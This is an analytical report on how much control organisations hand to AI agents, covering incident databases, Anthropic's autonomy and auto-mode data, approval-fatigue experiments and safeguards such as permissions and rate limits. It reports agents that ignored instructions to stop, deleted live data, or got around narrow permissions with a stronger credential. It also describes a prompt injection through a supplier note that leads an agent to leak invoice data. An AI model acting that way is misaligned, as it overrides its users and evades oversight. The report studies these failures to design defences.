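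Armed forces have used automatic weapons control for decades. The Phalanx gun, which entered service on US warships in 1980, can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile without a separate human order for each shot. Sailors choose when to switch it to automatic, and its software is closer to the pump rule than to an agent, so its long service is weak evidence of how language models would perform in command.

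Militaries keep most details of newer systems secret, so outsiders rely on broad statements such as the American Security Project's. A language model that drafts options for a commander would need very different safeguards from one that sends orders to drones. War games have shown that a model's advice can change when someone repeats the question, so even drafting options is less safe than it sounds.

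### The UAE's promise

The United Arab Emirates government has announced that AI agents will run 50 percent of the public sector, according to Khaleej Times' *As AI agent use grows in the UAE* (2026). The article gives no deadline and does not explain what the 50 percent measures.

A government could meet such a target in very different ways. If half of all services must use an agent somewhere, a licensing office could comply by having an agent send reminders while officials decide every application. If agents must decide half of all cases, the office would have to let them refuse licences, which would be a far larger transfer of power than anything in the surveys of business use.

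The agents that Khaleej Times describes belong to HelpAG, a private cybersecurity firm affiliated with the telecoms company Etisalat. HelpAG has launched more than 20 of them in its security operations centre over six months. Its chief executive says that an agent should have only one task. Other agents supervise these agents, and a human remains accountable for the results. The design is cautious, but HelpAG's use of agents is not evidence that any UAE ministry has let agents decide people's cases.

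The article also quotes a sales executive who says that AI agents already outnumber humans 46 to 1. He gives no definition or method, and the number is useless as a measure of delegated control. The UAE could show how much control its own government has delegated by publishing a list of services with the permissions of each agent and the share of cases that no official reviews.

### Whether the weakest adopt fastest

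The UAE can afford specialists and backups. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a study for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) are more worried about poor countries and places in conflict. They argue that AI systems there are less likely to undergo continuous evaluation, hostile testing or independent checks, so errors can distort policy or the distribution of resources for a long time before anyone notices.

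An aid system could learn to deliver quickly by neglecting people who are hard to reach. Suppose it serves 900 households in a town in one day and 100 remote households in ten days. The average delivery time is 1.9 days. If the system stops serving the remote households, the average for completed deliveries falls to one day. A manager who saw only that average would conclude that the service had improved.

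This convincingly explains why weak institutions detect errors late, but it does not show that they adopt AI fastest. Business surveys suggest the opposite, since large firms are well ahead of small ones in using AI. However, size is an imperfect guide to strength, as Knight Capital showed, and surveys of companies provide little evidence about aid agencies or the governments of poor countries.

Organisations that are worst at catching their agents' errors could suffer most of the harm even if they adopt agents more slowly. If 100 large organisations and 100 small ones adopted agents at rates in line with McKinsey's survey, 40 of the large ones and 22 of the small ones would use them. If each of these had one agent that made 100 errors a year, and the large organisations missed 5 percent of the errors while the small ones missed half, the large ones would miss 200 errors in total and the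 small ones 1,100. The shares of missed errors are invented for illustration.

### Slow where errors are costly?

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI will spread gradually. This view seems most persuasive where errors could do serious harm. To show that an agent mishandles fewer than 1 fault in 1,000, a utility would need to see it handle about 3,000 in a row without an error. At ten comparable faults a week, that would take almost six years, and the count would restart with each new version of the model.

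Much of the evidence from critical services shows AI in limited roles rather than a sudden handover of control to agents. Power and water companies mostly use AI to forecast, monitor and advise, and they have introduced agents to support decisions before letting them control anything. Hospitals keep doctors in charge of diagnosis. In the financial trading example, the language model supplies numbers to a conventional formula.

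Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury (2026) disagree, arguing in *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* that competition is pushing AI into use faster than people can control it. They cite the break-in at Hugging Face, but that happened during a developer's own test, so it is poor evidence about how fast hospitals or utilities adopt AI. Their point about competition is better, because the case for slow adoption assumes that organisations bear the harm from their own errors. A bank loses money when it approves a fraudulent payment, but the customer bears much of the harm when it wrongly declines a legitimate one, and fraud systems have been declining payments automatically for years.

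Even slow adoption can outpace safeguards if they spread more slowly. If ten of a country's 100 power plants connect an AI system to their controls each year, and five of the connected plants learn to run without it each year, then after six years 60 plants will use AI and 30 of them will have no manual fallback. This example is consistent with both Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption takes years and Pendleton and colleagues' view that it happens faster than safeguards are put in place.

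Critical services can also hand over control without anyone deciding to, and surveys of adoption can miss this. An engineer at a utility who has come to trust an AI agent may spend ten seconds reviewing each of its proposals instead of ten minutes, but the utility would still report that a person makes the decision. The utility could detect the change by recording how long its engineers take to approve proposals.

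## How often agents fail in use, and compared with whom

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of chances the agents had to fail. If reported deletions of live databases rise from 10 to 30 in a year while the use of agents grows tenfold, the rate of reported deletions falls by 70 percent. The rate also depends on the unit used to count those chances. One deletion per million commands, one per 20,000 tasks and one per company every ten years could all describe the same agent. The last figure is the most useful to a manager deciding whether to pay for a separate backup.

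### What the incident databases count

The AI Incident Database is a crowd-sourced collection of media reports on AI mishaps (Booth, TIME, 2026). It recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026). These totals are provisional because its figures for past years are still being revised (Our World in Data, *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, 2025).

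Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the database added 148 entries between May and July 2026. Atherton's February and May roundups listed 108 and 109. But these counts go by when an entry was added, not when the event happened, and they partly reflect what the editors were looking for. For example, after noticing reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched the local press for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people.

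The yearly total is a poor guide to how often agents make mistakes. Only 11 of the 148 entries are in the group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, which includes phishing sites and ransomware as well as an agent that reportedly tried to delete a Meta researcher's emails after she told it to stop. Across the whole database, about half of the incidents involve intentional harm, and the most common purpose of the AI system is making deepfake videos, according to MIT.

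The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has a much larger collection because it uses software to add entries. Its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,011 incidents and hazards in mid-November 2026, up from about 17,048 two months earlier.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor collects cases from the news. A news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (which did harm), hazards (which plausibly could) and unrelated news. The OECD does not check whether the articles are accurate.

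A hazard in the OECD monitor can have little to do with any failure. In November the monitor listed, as one entry each, a forecast that AI would eliminate 800,000 German jobs over 15 years and a case in which Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes, which were later recovered.

The OECD monitor can count a long-running story more than once, because its software is likely to record an article that appears more than four days after an event as a new event. It also had two entries for the same day, 12 November, about suspected cheating with smart glasses in the same South Korean accountancy exam.

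The OECD also publishes incidents as a share of all AI news, and says this share has fallen. The denominator is the volume of AI news, so more articles about AI companies' stock prices would lower the share without making any agent safer.

The raw count is also hard to interpret. AI News reports a monthly peak of 435 in January 2026, but the total grew by about 34 entries a day that autumn, or roughly 1,000 a month. Some of the new entries may be old cases, because the OECD has been reclassifying events from before November 2024 with its current method.

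### Cyera's 188 cases

In *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (2026), Halamish and Tokarev of Cyera, a data security company, tried to isolate the failures that matter most to the four-step argument. They gathered 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort them, and reviewed the results by hand. They judged 344 cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, they say, an autonomous AI system harmed a company's live systems with no attacker involved.

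Dividing 188 by 7,246 gives 2.6 percent, but this is a share of reports, not of agents or tasks. The percentage would have been lower if Cyera had collected more stories about deepfakes.

Several of the published examples do not clearly meet the rule for inclusion, which requires an autonomous system, a company's live system and no attacker. The retailer Sears exposed customer records in a publicly accessible database, which is a storage error rather than an action by an agent. One user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lost much of a Windows drive. Another found that the agent had moved about $1,446 in digital currency between two of the user's own accounts. Each of these two cases rests on one user's complaint on the software site GitHub. A longer version of the article by Halamish and Tokarev also counts "robotaxi mass freezes", although robotaxis are not language-model agents.

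The article does not specify which examples belong to the 188, and its three categories add up to 218. The extra 30 could be cases counted in two categories or drawn from the wider set of 344. The text gives 65 deletions, but the chart gives 69. Checking the total would require the list of cases.

Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, then a sharp rise from December, which they attribute to agents' growing permissions. But use was also growing quickly. According to Anthropic, the share of GitHub projects that coding agents work on has more than doubled since late 2025. More agents failing at the same rate would also produce more cases, and greater interest from journalists would lead to more of them being reported.

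Cyera published *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) as part of a series on the problem that its new product, Agent Guardian, is meant to solve. This commercial interest does not make the cases false, and Halamish and Tokarev admit that their collection favours dramatic incidents. Deletions make up nearly half of the 137 cases of real-world damage, and almost all of these involved a coding agent that could run destructive commands without confirmation. This is their most useful finding, because an operator can act on it without knowing the failure rate.

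### A million tool calls

Developers can count what agents do as well as what goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls drawn at random from the company's customer traffic in late 2025 and early 2026. Nearly half were for software engineering. Of all the calls, 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, 80 percent came from agents with at least one safeguard, and 73 percent appeared to have a human involved in some way.

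Even if few actions are irreversible, many tasks can include one. If a task takes 50 tool calls and each has an independent 0.8 percent chance of being irreversible, about a third of tasks will include at least one irreversible action (1 − 0.992⁵⁰ ≈ 0.33). In practice, these actions are probably concentrated in certain tasks, because an agent that writes to customers sends many emails, while one that edits code may send none.

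Claude made all of these ratings. It also scored each action's risk from 1 (no consequences if something went wrong) to 10 (possible substantial harm). Groups of similar actions that scored fairly high included retrieving patients' medical records (4.4) and installing fixes on live web applications (3.6). Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from reading the customers' data, so they checked the ratings against internal data where they could. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds, though it notes that customers may review the results later in ways it cannot observe.

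Whether an action is irreversible also depends on the organisation. A company with a separate backup can restore a deleted disk, but a deletion was nearly disastrous for PocketOS, whose backups were on the same disk. A rater who sees one tool call and the conversation around it usually cannot tell whether a separate backup exists. The 0.8 percent figure may therefore be too low for vulnerable institutions.

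In Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions, new users let Claude act without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions. Users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed.

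Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks. Monitoring only works if someone is watching and has time to react, and nine seconds would rarely be enough. Among Anthropic's wider customers, people were involved in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on the most complex. Claude Code partly compensates by stopping to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though it may not stop at the right moments.

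The study does not report how often the agents failed. Its closest evidence is on why people interrupted Claude, which 32 percent of the time was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Since people interrupted in 5 to 9 percent of turns, this suggests that they supplied context or corrections in roughly 2 to 3 percent of turns. The estimate includes cases where users had left out information themselves, and it excludes mistakes that nobody noticed while the agent was working.

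### What developers disclose

A hospital or water company that wants to know how often an agent fails before buying it will find little information. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which university researchers published in February 2026, examined 30 prominent agents. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23.

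Some of these developers may have run thorough tests and kept the results private, and so may the developers of the underlying models. Stanford HAI found that almost all leading developers publish scores for capability, but few publish scores for safety and fairness. According to AI News, Stanford HAI acknowledges that developers test for safety internally but says they rarely report the results in a form outsiders can compare. A buyer therefore cannot tell a well-tested agent from an untested one, and a developer gains little advantage from testing carefully.

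### Self-driving cars and human drivers

The data on self-driving cars are much better, because companies log every mile and US regulators require them to report crashes. Police records provide a comparison with human drivers. In 2025 researchers at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, published a study of 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Compared with human drivers in the same cities, Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 percent fewer that caused serious or fatal injuries.

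Waymo's own employees made this comparison, although outsiders can check the crash reports. The researchers raised the human crash rate because many human drivers never report minor crashes. If that correction had raised the rate by 50 percent and was entirely mistaken, a 92 percent reduction would become 88 percent (1 − 0.08 × 1.5), so the correction alone cannot explain a gap this large.

Which drivers the cars replace matters more. The average includes drunk, exhausted and reckless drivers, so a robotaxi that replaces a sober professional prevents fewer crashes than the headline figure implies. It may prevent more if it takes home people who would have driven drunk. Waymo also chooses where its cars operate, and remote staff respond to the cars' requests for guidance in confusing situations. The study therefore compares human drivers with software and people working together in selected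 areas, and the result may not apply to other cities or to a company with fewer remote staff.

The evidence on deaths is thinner because fatal crashes are rare. Kalra and Paddock calculated for the research organisation RAND in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. This is the 3/n rule applied to the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The Waymo study covered about a fifth of that distance. Its strong evidence on injuries gives good reason to expect fewer deaths, but does not establish how many fewer.

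### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and in the road, blocking other traffic. The company suspended its service until the next day.

The cars had instructions to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and Waymo said that they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But a car sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm what it had detected. The power cut made many cars do this at once, so requests piled up and the cars waited.

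A queue like this can appear suddenly. Suppose, for illustration, that staff can answer 20 requests a minute. At 15 requests a minute almost nobody waits long, but at 25 the backlog grows by five every minute and reaches 300 after an hour. An organisation whose agents ask people for approval has the same problem, because emergencies make the agents unsure and the staff busy at the same time.

Human drivers also handle dark junctions badly, and some drive straight through, but they make different mistakes and do not all wait for the same small group of people. The cars' failures were correlated, like those of the ten banks with one model. Each car's caution would have caused little trouble on an ordinary day, but together the cars obstructed streets that emergency crews might have needed.

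A crash rate does not include cars that stop without hitting anything. It also leaves out some of the other cases in Atherton's roundup, such as a Waymo car that reportedly obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. Waymo's cars can be much safer per mile than human drivers and still make a city's emergency worse. A regulator would need to measure both crashes and obstruction, for example by also counting the minutes that stationary cars block a road.

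### The cost of waiting

Keeping a safer system off the road also leads to deaths that it would have prevented. About 40,000 people die on US roads each year. If self-driving cars took over a tenth of all driving and had 80 percent fewer deaths per mile, about 3,200 fewer people would die each year (40,000 × 0.1 × 0.8). In a 2017 RAND study, Kalra and Groves compared allowing self-driving cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. In most of their scenarios the earlier start saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades.

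Their reasoning depends on cars improving with experience and on early crashes not provoking a ban. It also counts every life the same, although a pedestrian hit by a robotaxi may never have chosen to use one. These objections affect how a city should introduce the cars, but waiting would still cause deaths.

The same argument could apply to language-model agents. People delete live databases too. In January 2017 an engineer at the software company GitLab deleted one by mistake, several of the company's backup methods failed, and it lost about six hours of data. Nobody has published comparable rates of such errors for agents and engineers, but if agents made them less often, a company that refused to use agents would suffer more deletions.

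The average error rate would not be enough to decide whether to use an agent, because the decision also depends on how quickly the institution would detect a rare, large failure. In a hypothetical hospital, staff send 2 percent of 50,000 referrals a year to the wrong department, and an agent would send 1.5 percent, misdirecting 250 fewer patients a year. But if there were also a 5 percent chance each year that a faulty update would misdirect 10,000 patients before anyone noticed, the agent would make an expected 500 additional errors a year, and the hospital should keep its staff on the job. If the hospital could detect the fault within a day, after 200 referrals, the expected addition would be only ten, and it should use the agent.

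To make this calculation for real, an organisation would need:

- the number of tasks of each kind that agents perform, and the share they get wrong, based on random checks and not on complaints;
- the error rate of the staff who would otherwise do the same tasks;
- the severity of the errors, and how many of them staff can undo;
- the number of cases that a single fault affects before someone stops it;
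- the harm that people suffer while they wait for an overstretched human service.

The hospital could collect much of this by randomly assigning referrals to staff or to the agent for a few months, with a person approving the agent's choices. Reviewers could then judge all the choices without knowing who made them, including the agent's original choices where the approver had changed them. With error rates of 2 and 1.5 percent, the hospital would need roughly 11,000 referrals on each side for a good chance of detecting the difference, which is feasible for a hospital of this size. One hospital would probably not encounter the faulty update during such a trial. Estimating that risk would take records from many hospitals that use the same model, including reports of faults that staff caught before they harmed a patient.

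## Technical and organisational limits on what an agent can do

A hospital or an electricity company can limit the damage from an agent's errors without knowing how often the agent makes them. It can restrict which actions the agent can take, how fast it takes them and who must approve them. It can also prepare to undo the agent's work or to operate without the agent.

### Why an instruction is not a limit

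An operator who wants to protect customer records can write "never delete a record" in the agent's prompt or withhold the permission to delete. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) explains that the instruction only makes a deletion less likely. If the instruction cuts attempted deletions from 1 in 100 tasks to 1 in 10,000, an agent that performs 1,000 tasks a day will still attempt one about every ten days. Those attempts fail if the agent lacks permission to delete.

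*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an agent that began deleting messages from a safety researcher's inbox even though she had told it to "confirm before acting".

Withholding a permission also helps against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) compares this with the access controls in an operating system, which restrict what a malicious program can do even though they can't stop a fraudster from persuading someone to run it. This works only if every action is checked against the agent's permissions. An agent that is supposed to call the checking software itself may skip the call, and an agent with narrow permissions can get around them if it finds a more powerful credential, as happened at PocketOS.

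Checking an agent's actions one at a time misses some violations. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file and then ask to send it to the auditor. The request looks acceptable because the agent may send files and the auditor is an approved recipient, but sending the file would disclose the data the user wanted to withhold.

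Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which data went into each file and compares the combined effect of the agent's steps with the user's restriction. They tested it on two small open models, each in 120 runs that contained an attack. When software blocked everything the monitor flagged or could not assess, the number of runs with a forbidden action fell from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model completed four fewer of 120 legitimate tasks. But when the monitor had information about only part of the agent's actions, completion of legitimate tasks fell to 77 percent. An organisation whose older programs keep poor logs would probably have the same problem.

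### Eight measures and the failures they stop

| Measure | Failure it stops | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | An agent uses its access for something outside its job | Experiments with software that blocks actions; incident reports |
| Separate test and live systems | A mistake in a test copy damages the real service | Incident reports |
| Confirmation of irreversible actions | One bad decision does lasting harm | Experiments with human reviewers, with mixed results |
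| Isolated backups | An agent destroys the data and its copies together | Incident reports |
| Rate limits and automatic cut-offs | A repeated error spreads faster than staff can react | Analogy with automated trading |
| Staged rollout | A faulty update affects every case at once | Analogy with other software and safety engineering |
| More than one supplier | An outage at one company stops the service | Calculation and analogy |
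| Rehearsed manual fallback | Staff cannot run the service without the agent | Analogy with older kinds of automation |

Incident reports can show that a missing safeguard would have prevented a particular loss, but not how many losses it prevents in general.

Test and live systems are separate only if no credential in the test copy works on the live system. Backups should be stored in an account that the agent's credentials cannot reach, and staff should practise restoring them, since several of GitLab's backup methods failed when the company needed them.

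A rate limit caps the damage an agent can do before anyone notices a problem. Suppose a hospital's agent normally cancels at most 15 appointments an hour, and a fault makes it cancel ten a minute. If staff notice after an hour, 600 patients have lost their appointments, whereas a limit of 20 an hour would have kept the number to 20. The limit has to block actions automatically, which Knight Capital's $2 million limit did not do, and someone must be able to raise it when an emergency requires many cancellations.

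Staged rollout, in which an update is first used for only a small share of cases, also limits the harm a faulty update can do. The faulty update in the hospital example misdirected 10,000 referrals before anyone noticed. If the hospital had used the update for only 2 percent of referrals during that time, 200 would have been misdirected.

Accidents are too rare to show when an agent is ready for the next stage. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) recommends defining the conditions in which a system may operate, then counting anomalies and near misses. Some near misses are easy to overlook. In Dietterich's example, a self-driving car keeps the required two metres from a pedestrian only because the pedestrian jumped out of the way. Similarly, an agent's record may look clean because a colleague keeps quietly correcting its plans. Dietterich writes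 mainly about cars and computer vision, so his method would need testing on language-model agents.

A second AI supplier protects against outages better than against errors. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), cites a study of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time.

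Manual fallback depends on people who still know how to do the work. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving a share of decisions for humans. In the earlier example, if the company kept a random fifth of the 200 faults for its five engineers, each would handle at least eight a year instead of two, including ordinary ones. The company could also switch the agent off for one shift a month and measure how much slower the service becomes.

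### An agent that dispatches repair crews

An electricity company might want an agent to send repair crews to faults. For each action the agent could take, the company can ask whether it could undo the action, how much harm a mistake could do, and whether anyone would notice it in time.

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Possible harm | Time to notice | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a free crew to a routine fault | Yes, by radio | A short delay | Minutes | Agent alone |
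| Text a customer an arrival time | Yes, with a second text | Annoyance | Hours | Agent alone |
| Pull a crew off an unfinished job | Partly | A longer power cut | Minutes | Approval |
| Postpone a repair at a home with medical equipment | Only if someone notices in time | Death | Perhaps too long | Approval |
| Close a fault report as repaired | Yes | Days without power | Days | Alone if the meter shows power, otherwise approval |
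| Switch a line back on | No | Electrocution of a crew | Too late | Never |
| Delete fault records or change its own permissions | Perhaps not | Hidden errors | Weeks | Never |

The agent can act alone when the company can easily undo the action, the harm is small and someone will notice before it grows. Anyone can reopen a closed fault report, but it disappears from the list that staff watch, so they may not notice if the fault remains. Software can check the meter for remaining faults, which is quicker and more reliable than asking a dispatcher to guess.

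The agent should have no working credential for the actions marked "never". A person in the control room switches the line on after the crew confirms it is clear.

Rules that check each action separately are not enough here either. The agent might postpone a remote village's repair by one day ten times in a row, even though each delay looks reasonable, or reassign all 40 crews within a minute. The company could require approval to postpone the same repair a third time and cap the number of reassignments in any ten minutes.

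*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a similar division in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that acts for its user on websites. Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

If the dispatch agent takes 300 actions a day, 20 of them need approval, and each approval takes three minutes, a dispatcher spends an hour a day on approvals. Approving all 300 would take 15 hours. In a storm with ten times as many faults, approving only the actions that need it would still take ten hours. Reid and colleagues advise setting a maximum load for each reviewer in advance and, when requests exceed it, slowing or pausing less important agents or adding reviewers.

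### When approval becomes a formality

Approval protects the company only if the dispatcher refuses unsafe requests. In a test by Hossain and colleagues, 80 volunteers each approved or denied 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens, with 20 volunteers per screen.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
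|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

People clearly approved fewer unsafe requests when the screen showed more information. The benefit of rearranging the same facts is uncertain, since the adjusted difference could plausibly be anywhere from 20 points better to 4 points worse. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. These volunteers also saw far more unsafe requests than a dispatcher would, which may have kept them alert.

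In Yan's experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group decided on every action, and a second decided only on those a model had flagged. A third group set its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

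The group that wrote its own rules blocked the fewest of the seven actions, about 40 percent, compared with 60 percent for people who decided on everything and 54 percent for those who relied on the model's flags. The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Yan assigned some later participants only to this group, so assignment was not fully random, and the difference between this group and the one that relied on the model's flags was not statistically significant after correction.

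The second group's result is the most worrying for an organisation that relies on approval. The model had flagged all seven excessive actions, and people still approved 46 percent of them. Some of these approvals were harmless, since most people were happy for the agent to call the airport and confirm a flight. But people also approved 40 percent of the other six actions.

Neither experiment lasted long enough to show how people behave after hundreds of requests. Anthropic tested this with Claude Code. According to a summary by Hyrax, testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 percent), and the share fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of all permission prompts.

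A high approval rate alone doesn't show that approval has become a formality, because most requests may be safe. It has become one when people approve bad requests about as often as good ones. Late in a session, the testers approved about 95 percent of dangerous commands, close to the 97 percent of all requests that ordinary users approve. These figures come from different groups, but they suggest that approval hardly depended on what was requested. An organisation can check its own staff in the same way by planting known errors among the requests, as Reid and colleagues recommend.

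Asking for human review more often can therefore make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two guards, one that refers five actions a day to a person and one that refers 500. If ten of the day's actions are dangerous, the second guard refers all ten, but the tired reviewer catches only one. The first guard refers four, and an attentive reviewer catches three. The catch rates are invented, but the fatigue in Anthropic's test makes the pattern plausible.

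Approval can also fail because the reviewer can't see what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents that harmed people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had switched off the prompts. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, such as when it showed a routine-looking command but not the contents of the script it ran.

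### Software as the reviewer

Anthropic addresses this by having a second AI system review most commands. In the test that Hyrax summarises, this reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent, and its performance did not decline as it reviewed more commands. In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic review the default for individual and team customers. Anthropic designed the test and sells the product, but the gap between 89 and 13.6 percent is too large to dismiss for that reason alone.

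An independent test, described in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, was much less favourable. The automatic reviewer missed 81 percent of the risky actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous situations. Many of the missed actions were file edits, which never went through the reviewer. The two tests used different cases, so both results can be right. An automatic reviewer may be good at recognising plainly dangerous commands but poor at judging whether a user meant to authorise something. Because the reviewer is a model making a judgement, an electricity company should not rely on it to keep a line switched off.

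### Several agents at once

The dispatch agent has no credential for switching on a power line, but an agent in the control room might. If the dispatch agent asks for power to a street, and the control-room agent treats the request as an order from its own operator, the line could go live while a crew is working on it. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents pass on only the authority a task needs, and that software check current authorisation at every sensitive action instead of once at the start.

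Agents can also launch other agents, which may keep running after someone stops the first. Reid and colleagues suggest a shutdown signal that reaches every launched agent, automatic expiry, and a limit on how many agents can run at once.

False information spreads easily between agents. In AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it was not real. Using models from different companies did not prevent the mistake. A label showing the file's creator and source would have made the mistake easier to spot.

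Agents that exchange forms with required fields are less likely to make such errors than agents that exchange free text. If the departure airport field in a travel request is empty, the booking agent can stop and ask instead of assuming the traveller will leave from head office.

A company can impose these measures on its own agents. Where several companies share a platform, they need common rules, and on the open internet a company can only verify and contain what reaches its own systems. The electricity company may start dealing with outside agents without noticing if a customer's agent begins reporting faults. Reid and colleagues found that organisations still rarely connect agents to one another on purpose, so there is little operating experience for judging the safeguards. They present the safeguards as options, not requirements.

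### Who decides in a crisis

The right division of authority can change with the situation. In their proposal for bounded autonomy in infrastructure, Sharma and Pursiainen match four modes to different kinds of work:

- Machines act without routine human involvement where people are too slow, as in balancing an electricity grid within milliseconds, but inside preset safety limits.
- A person supervises and can take over during steady operation and predictive maintenance.
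- A person must approve each high-consequence action, such as restoring service after a failure.
- In a crisis, people set the goals and limits and decide the trade-offs, and the AI works within them.

Under this proposal, the electricity company would supervise ordinary dispatch but let managers decide during a major storm whether a hospital or a water plant gets power first. Sharma and Pursiainen sensibly don't assume that human approval is always safer. But their proposal gives people the most responsibility when they are under the most pressure. They acknowledge that stress and information overload impair judgement, so they call for simulation training and exercises. The scheme draws on safety standards and research on crises, but they have not tested it.

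### The case against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues against building the most independent agents at all. It ranks systems on five levels. At the lowest, a model's output has no effect on what a program does next. At the next three levels, the model chooses between paths, then which tools to use, then which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, a fully autonomous agent can write and run its own code beyond limits that people have set.

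Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk rises each time people give an agent more control. Language models make errors at every level of autonomy, but an agent that takes many steps can build on an error before anyone sees it. At the first four levels, developers decide what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code might create a security breach that they did not foresee, or a process that gets around a safeguard. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit from full autonomy that would justify these risks, and prefer agents that people still partly control.

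In 1980, US computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. This is a good argument for a human check when there is time for one, but it does not apply to a relay that must disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second.

The argument rests on a review of research and product descriptions, so it does not measure how fast risk rises between levels. Risk also depends on which systems the agent can access. A coding agent that writes and runs programs overnight in an isolated test copy of a system can do less harm than a simpler agent that chooses from ten fixed commands on a live power grid. The isolated agent stays within preset limits, so the ban would not cover it if developers applied the definition strictly.

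The main objection to limits is that they remove much of what makes agents useful. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that a user who has to approve every file change and command can't start a large task and walk away. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls a sandbox, which isolates the agent from other systems, safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability. Anthropic also says team and enterprise customers who use automatic review submit about 25 percent more code changes. But these customers chose to use it and may have been more productive anyway, and more changes do not necessarily mean better software.

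This reply is strongest against constant human approval. Automatic limits can interfere much less with the agent's work, as the monitor built by Hossain and colleagues did when it had complete records. They can even improve the agent's results. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) added simple checks in ordinary code, which compared each proposed action with the rules and the database before it ran. Both safety and task success improved on the benchmark it used. Success on that benchmark depends on the final state of the database, so preventing a wrong change can turn a failure into a success.

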